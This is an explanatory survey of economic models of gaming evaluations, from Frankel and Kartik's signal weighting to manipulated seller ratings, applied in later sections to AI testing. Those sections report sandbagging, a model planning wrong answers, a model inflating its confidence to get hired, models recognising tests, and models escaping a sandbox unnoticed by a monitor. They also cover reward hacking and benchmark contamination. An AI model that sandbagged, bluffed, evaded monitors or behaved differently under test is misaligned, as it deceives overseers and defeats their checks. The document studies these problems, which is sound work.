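Here β is the weight on the data. (In Holmström's model, β was the discount factor and m was the mean of ability.) The observer wants y to match η, the result the agent would produce without gaming. The agent wants y to be as high as possible, and raising x above η costs (x − η)²/(2mγ), where γ is the agent's gaming ability and m measures how easily all agents can manipulate the result. One more unit of x gains the agent β and costs (x − η)/(mγ) at the margin. Setting the two equal gives

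x = η + mβγ

The more weight the observer puts on the data, the more agents distort them. If γ were the same for everyone, the distortion would be too, and the observer could remove it by adjusting β₀, as in the earlier models.

Suppose instead that η and γ are independent, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. The observer can still use β₀ to remove the average distortion, but not the differences between agents. The expected squared error is then

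(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from ignoring part of the real differences in η, and the second is the error from letting differences in gaming ability affect the decision. An observer who ignores the data has an error of 1, and so does one who sets β to 1, which would be ideal if nobody gamed the result.

Now let the observer adjust the weight after seeing how agents behave. The best weight for a given set of data is the covariance of x and η divided by the variance of x, here 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight agents were responding to. If agents were responding to a weight of 1, the best weight is 0.5. Once the observer adopts 0.5, agents game less, the data become more informative, and the best weight rises to 0.8. The adjustments shrink, and the weight settles at about 0.68, where the weight agents respond to is also the best one for the data they produce. This is the equilibrium,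 and its expected squared error is 0.318.

An observer who can commit to a weight in advance does better with 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.289. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely increases the error on the existing data, because 0.68 is already the best weight for that data. It also leads agents to game less, which makes the data more accurate. Frankel and Kartik prove that in their model the best committed weight is always lower than any positive equilibrium weight.

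The same formulas illustrate the effect of higher stakes, which Frankel and Kartik treat as one interpretation of a higher m. If m doubles to 2, the equilibrium weight falls to 0.5 and the error rises from 0.318 to 0.5. By committing, the observer then lowers the weight to about 0.42 and the error to 0.46, which is still much higher than the 0.318 before the stakes rose.

Such a commitment is hard to keep because the observer gains by breaking it once the data arrive. If agents expect a weight of 0.59 and behave accordingly, the best weight for their data is 0.74, and switching to it would cut the error further, to 0.258. Agents who foresee the switch will game more from the start, and the observer will end up back at a weight of 0.68.

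Competition makes the problem worse. A bank that deliberately gives credit scores too little weight makes poorer lending decisions than its rivals, and borrowers will keep trying to improve their scores as long as other banks rely on them. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges and admissions tests. A dominant search engine is better placed, since websites tailor their pages to its particular rules. In a competitive market, keeping the weight low might require government intervention or collusion. Ian Ball studied another possibility in 2020, in which a separate body combines several measures into one score. That body can commit to the formula even if the people who use the score cannot commit to how they will use it.

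Giving the data less weight is not always right. A student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well at college, in which case the college partly wants to find gaming ability. With m at 1 and the two qualities independent, the observer should commit to more weight than in equilibrium if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the observer is trying to predict. An employer who values the extra output for its own sake may also want a higher weight, while a government that cares about the effort citizens waste on gaming its rules should choose a lower one.

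### Less credible perfect scores

Ratings with a maximum can also lose information because agents of very different quality can all reach the top. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models an online marketplace where sellers can pay to raise their displayed rating, for example by buying reviews, and some can do so more cheaply than others. Buyers understand this and judge each rating by the share of sellers displaying it who are good. The platform also rewards high ratings, perhaps with a badge or a better place in search results, whatever buyers think of them.

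In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 sellers, half of them good. Without manipulation, 200 would have a rating of 5.0, of whom 90 per cent are good. Another 300 would have 4.9, with 70 per cent good, and 500 would have 4.0, with 22 per cent good. The platform then introduces a bonus for a perfect rating, and 60 per cent of the sellers at each lower rating manipulate their ratings up to 5.0. The top group grows to 680 sellers, of whom 55 per cent are good. The sellers who remain at 4.9 are still 70 per cent good, so a seller with a nearly perfect rating is now more likely to be good than one with a perfect rating. Sellers at 4.9 may still want to move up, because the bonus makes up for buyers' lower opinion of the top group.

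Nguyen shows that such a reversal between neighbouring ratings can happen only if the higher rating carries an extra reward. Without the reward, no seller would pay to reach a rating that buyers trust no more than the one below it. Only sellers who had earned the higher rating honestly would then display it, so buyers would trust it more than the lower one.

A larger bonus makes the ratings less useful even though buyers interpret them correctly. If 95 per cent of the lower-rated sellers in the example moved up to 5.0, 960 of the 1,000 would display that rating, and just over half of them would be good, about the same as in the whole population. A seller rated 4.9 would still have a 70 per cent chance of being good, but only 15 sellers would have that rating. Nguyen therefore recommends that platforms check how common each rating is as well as how far buyers can trust it.

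Unlike Frankel and Kartik's model, these results assume that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating find manipulation equally costly and equally rewarding. If bad sellers were more likely to cheat, the sellers who remained at that rating would be better on average, and ratings might not lose information in the same way. Nguyen cites a 2022 study of Amazon by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, which found that the products with purchased reviews were mostly of low quality. This is consistent with the assumption being true or false, since low-quality products would also have lower honest ratings and more to gain from raising them. Other research has found that product purchases can peak at ratings below the maximum, but Nguyen notes that prices, placement and the number of reviews could also explain this.

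## AI systems and developers as agents under evaluation, 2018 to 2026

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, began to borrow economic models of agency around 2018. A company that delegates work to an AI system has to get the system to do what the company wants, just as an employer does with a manager. But there are good reasons to doubt that results about managers apply to AI systems.

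Most agency models assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, even if the employer cannot see which one the agent chooses. A central worry about advanced AI, however, is that a system will do something harmful that nobody had thought of. Economists can model an employer who does not know all the possible actions, but the harm then follows almost directly from that assumption. The models also rarely include an agent who is more capable than the employer, and they usually assume that courts enforce contracts. Small changes in the set-up can reverse their conclusions.

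The doubt about enforcement matters little for career-concerns models, because Holmström's manager has no contract tied to output. The doubt about the capability gap matters more, because employers can correct exactly for effort only if they can work out what the manager will do, and that is hard when the agent has options they have not considered.

Only one paper on AI appears to mention career concerns by name, and none appears to mention signal jamming. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) mentions Holmström's "career concerns" in its review of related work but uses a different model. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) cites Holmström on reputation without using the term "career concerns". It predicts that AI agents will compete for jobs, and it lists benchmark scores among the things that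 build an agent's reputation.

### Matching the model to AI tests

The parts of Holmström's model have close counterparts in AI testing. The AI system is the agent, and its capability or alignment replaces ability. The observer is the evaluator, which may be the developer, a government institute or a customer. The hidden action is gaming, meaning anything that improves the result without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. Deployment or continued use replaces the wage.

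One difference is that evaluators can test an AI system many times at little cost. In the two-period example of Holmström's model, employers put a weight of 0.5 on a single result. The average of 100 results has a hundredth of the noise variance, so it gives a better estimate of ability and its weight would be 0.99. If a single act of gaming inflated all 100 results, this greater weight would make gaming more worthwhile, and the agent's best level of gaming would rise from 0.45 to 0.89.

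The manager in Holmström's model does not know their own ability, but an AI system may know a good deal about its own. Zhang and colleagues assume that an AI agent learns about itself through costly internal experiments and is usually better informed than the market. A system with unintended goals might also recognise them when its evaluators cannot, and such knowledge brings the situation closer to signalling.

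Evaluators would also need to know how much a system can inflate its results. A developer may have some idea from training the system, but an outside evaluator has less information, and each new model may inflate its results in a different way. The evaluator may then be able to correct only the average result.

The model also requires some process that selects the best response. A system could select it by reasoning about the test, but training can produce the same behaviour without any reasoning. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experiment with digital organisms. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others.

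### Why expecting gaming does not remove it

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, the output receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Let p(x) be the probability that the system produces output x, and R(x) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of p(x)R(x) over all outputs. Training adjusts the system's parameters in the direction that raises this sum fastest, which is called the policy gradient:

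gradient = Σ R(x) ∇p(x)

Here ∇p(x) is the change in the probability of x when the parameters change slightly. Now suppose the evaluator expects gaming to add â to the reward and subtracts that amount from every reward:

Σ (R(x) − â) ∇p(x) = Σ R(x) ∇p(x) − â Σ ∇p(x)

The probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero and the last term disappears. The gradient is unchanged, and training rewards gaming just as strongly.

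Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 5 and an inflated one earns 8. If the system inflates with probability q, its expected reward is 5 + 3q. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes this to 3 + 3q, which rises just as fast with q, so training still pushes q towards 1. Once the system always inflates, the evaluator can subtract 3 and correctly read each answer as worth 5. An honest answer would then score only 2, just as a manager who coasts looks less able than they are.

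Developers routinely subtract such a constant, called a baseline, to make gradient estimates less noisy. The argument holds only if the deduction is the same whatever the system does. A deduction at every step of a task, for instance, would create an incentive to finish early. A penalty only on inflated answers would also change the gradient, but the evaluator would have to detect them. If the evaluator caught half of them and never penalised an honest answer, the penalty would have to exceed 6.

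A test that takes place after training does not by itself encourage gaming, but it can do so if developers keep the versions that score best or if the system anticipates the consequences of the result.

### Deliberate underperformance

An AI system may also have a reason to look less capable than it is. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) defines "capability sandbagging" as intentionally underperforming on capability tests to avoid the restrictions a high score would trigger. One sign is correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

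Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It worked out the correct answers and planned to submit some wrong ones, then decided that the test was probably about its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, lowers the score instead of inflating it. An evaluator who expects sandbagging adjusts the score upward, just as an entrant in a price war adds back the profit it thinks the incumbent has taken from it. If the system did its best, this adjustment would make it look more capable than it is.

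In the models of the 1980s, however, an agent gives up more the further it takes the hidden action, which limits the distortion, whereas a capable AI system may give up almost nothing by answering wrongly. Strong systems could then imitate weak ones completely, so a low score would provide little information about capability. A high score would still be informative, provided the system had not seen the answers beforehand, because a weak system cannot raise its score by deliberately underperforming.

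### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues study an AI agent that reports how confident it is before a user decides whether to hire it. The user can do a task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee and risk failure. If she values success at 10 and avoiding the effort at 6, and the fee is 2, she should delegate whenever the agent's chance of success is above 60 per cent.

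The agent knows whether its chance of success on each task is high or low, and it reports one or the other. It may be honest or strategic. Agents also differ in ability, and more able ones get easy tasks more often. The user knows neither the agent's honesty nor its ability. A strategic agent wants only to collect fees, which it receives whether or not it succeeds. The user sees how the agent performs only if she delegates, so an agent can avoid a damaging failure by reporting low confidence.

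The game has two rounds, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either. In the last round, a strategic agent no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it reports high confidence whenever that will get it hired. If the user expects honesty in the first round, she attributes any failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, since an honest agent would sometimes fail too. A false report therefore doesn't damage the agent's reputation, so a strategic agent will make one.

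How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. If the user would trust it even after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it compares today's fee with the risk of losing the next. Let δ be the weight on today's fee, 1 − δ the weight on the next one, and L the chance of success on a hard task. The agent bluffs every time if

δ > (1 − δ)(1 − L)

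If L is 0.15, this means a δ above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It may also under-report on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, it claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of hard tasks, meaning those it would probably fail. It almost never under-reported, claiming high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks. The 56 per cent average includes 36 combinations in which, according to the theory, no report could affect the model's pay. Where the theory predicted that the model would always bluff, it did so on 72 per cent of hard tasks.

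In 95 per cent of the cases where the model predicted different payoffs for the two reports, it chose the one with the higher predicted payoff. But it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a high report, putting the chance at 68 per cent on average in settings where she was certain to accept. It also bluffed as if one failure could lose her trust, even in settings where a failure could not.

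In a second experiment, the model estimated its chances of correctly answering multiple-choice mathematics questions. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82 per cent and its accuracy 73 per cent. The game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. It also halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which made its confidence reports less useful.

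A user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent reported, 71 per cent of that loss would remain, because there are only two possible reports and a bluff looks the same as a true report of high confidence. In Holmström's model, the observer can fully correct for the agent's effort because it shifts every result by the same known amount.

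The experiment is good evidence that a language model will distort its reports when it is rewarded for being hired. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the incentives are less explicit and the users are real people rather than a simulated user who updates her beliefs perfectly. The game also differs from signal jamming because the agent has private information about each task and faces no direct penalty for a false report.

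### When a system suspects a test

An AI system that recognises a test can behave well there and differently elsewhere. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This alone does not show that the model gamed the test. The danger comes from a difference between the rates in testing and in real use, because a system that was equally suspicious in both would have no basis for behaving differently.

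*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reports that the institute also found that models sometimes behaved differently when they were being monitored.

In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows that they have become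 better at hiding their actions, but it does not show that they are inclined to do so.

Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat tests as games against a system that may behave strategically. They give the example of a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. The company will deploy it on 10,000 real tasks only if it passes all 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a random 1 per cent of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so a perfect record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

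A misaligned assistant that could recognise tests would pass all of them, so the odds would stay at 50:50. It would have little reason to fail one if, as *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* supposes, it cares about outcomes in the world and not in a simulation. The result differs from Holmström's because only the misaligned assistant changes its behaviour, which removes the difference the evaluator was looking for.

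Preventing the assistant from distinguishing tests from real tasks helps, but less than the first calculation suggests. Suppose it must write insecure code at the same rate in both and wants to do so as often as possible after deployment. Its best rate is about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, it passes all the tests 37 per cent of the time and, if deployed, writes insecure code about ten times. A perfect record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 to 27 per cent.

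### Developers as agents

A developer can game a test even if its AI system has no goals. One way is contamination, in which questions from a public benchmark end up in the training data. In *GAPERON*, a report on their family of French and English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) explain that they decided not to remove benchmark questions from their training data, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly.

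They model this decision as a game in which each developer chooses a level of contamination, c, between 0 and 1. Contamination helps a developer only in so far as it exceeds the average level of the others. It also makes the model somewhat worse at other things and carries a risk of detection. With invented numbers, a developer's payoff might be

3 × (c − average c of the others) − c − 4c² − 0.1

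The second term is the damage to the model, the third is a penalty of 4 multiplied by the detection probability, c², and the last is a fixed cost of contaminating at all. Each developer's best level of contamination is 0.25, whatever the others do. When everyone chooses it, the first term is zero and each developer's payoff is −0.60. If nobody contaminated, each payoff would be zero. But a developer who stopped alone would fall behind the others and have a payoff of −0.75.

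Developers in the contamination game face the same trap as Stein's managers, but for a different reason. Their advantage disappears because only relative scores matter and everyone inflates equally, not because anyone infers quality or corrects the scores. Real developers probably contaminate to different degrees, which would distort the rankings as well as the scores.

Contamination can also increase without anyone deciding to cheat. Godey and colleagues found that the training data of the language model OLMo-2 contained exact matches for 24 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, compared with 1 per cent for its predecessor. Developers often use automatic filters to select high-quality text, and some filters rate exam-style questions very highly. If a developer keeps only the top 5 per cent of documents, such a filter could make a leaked question about 20 times more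 common. An outside observer would struggle to guess how much to subtract from the resulting scores.

### Keeping the test secret

Evaluators can make gaming harder by hiding which tasks they will use. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed list, developers have no reason to improve at anything else. If it picks a task at random from a private list, a developer does best by training for each task in proportion to how likely it seems to be on the list.

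This can even encourage developers to work on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as they believe the evaluator might test them. The remedy then depends on developers being wrong about the evaluator, whereas in the equilibrium of a signal-jamming model, each side's beliefs about the other are correct.

Repeated testing gradually corrects the developers' mistake. In a model with 400 possible tasks, if the evaluator reveals four per round, Truong and colleagues' upper bound on the resulting harm reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. Revealing one task per round would keep the bound to a fifth of its maximum, but scores based on a single task are very noisy. The evaluator can partly avoid this trade-off by continually finding and filling gaps in its list of tasks. In simulations based on a large set of benchmark questions, the harm kept growing when the evaluator didn't fill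 the gaps, and rose and then fell when it did.

Finding new tasks is slow, however. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check, and their effect depends on developers' beliefs, which an evaluator may not be able to measure.

### Neglect of what the test leaves out

In Truong and colleagues' model, developers really improve at the tasks they expect to face, but neglect others. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studies this problem in AI systems, using Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of an agent dividing effort between several tasks.

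Suppose an answer has two equally important qualities, accuracy and clarity, and the evaluator measures only accuracy. The system puts a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on clarity, because its training has only partly taught it to improve unmeasured qualities. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the system spends 80 per cent of its effort on accuracy and 20 per cent on clarity. Total quality is then about 5 per cent below the maximum, which an even split would achieve.

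Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems gain access to more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of these pairs creates something new to check, an evaluator whose budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of what matters. The conclusion depends on that assumption and on the evaluation having some influence on how the system divides its effort.

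This is not signal jamming, because the measured accuracy is real and the evaluator need not be estimating the system's ability. Measuring clarity would restore the lost clarity, but knowing exactly how the system divides its effort would not. Wang and Huang leave the effects of reputation to future work.

New questions can help evaluators tell whether a developer has trained on leaked answers or has only neglected what the benchmark leaves out. In the first case, the system should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In the second, it should score about as well on those questions but show weakness on other kinds of task.
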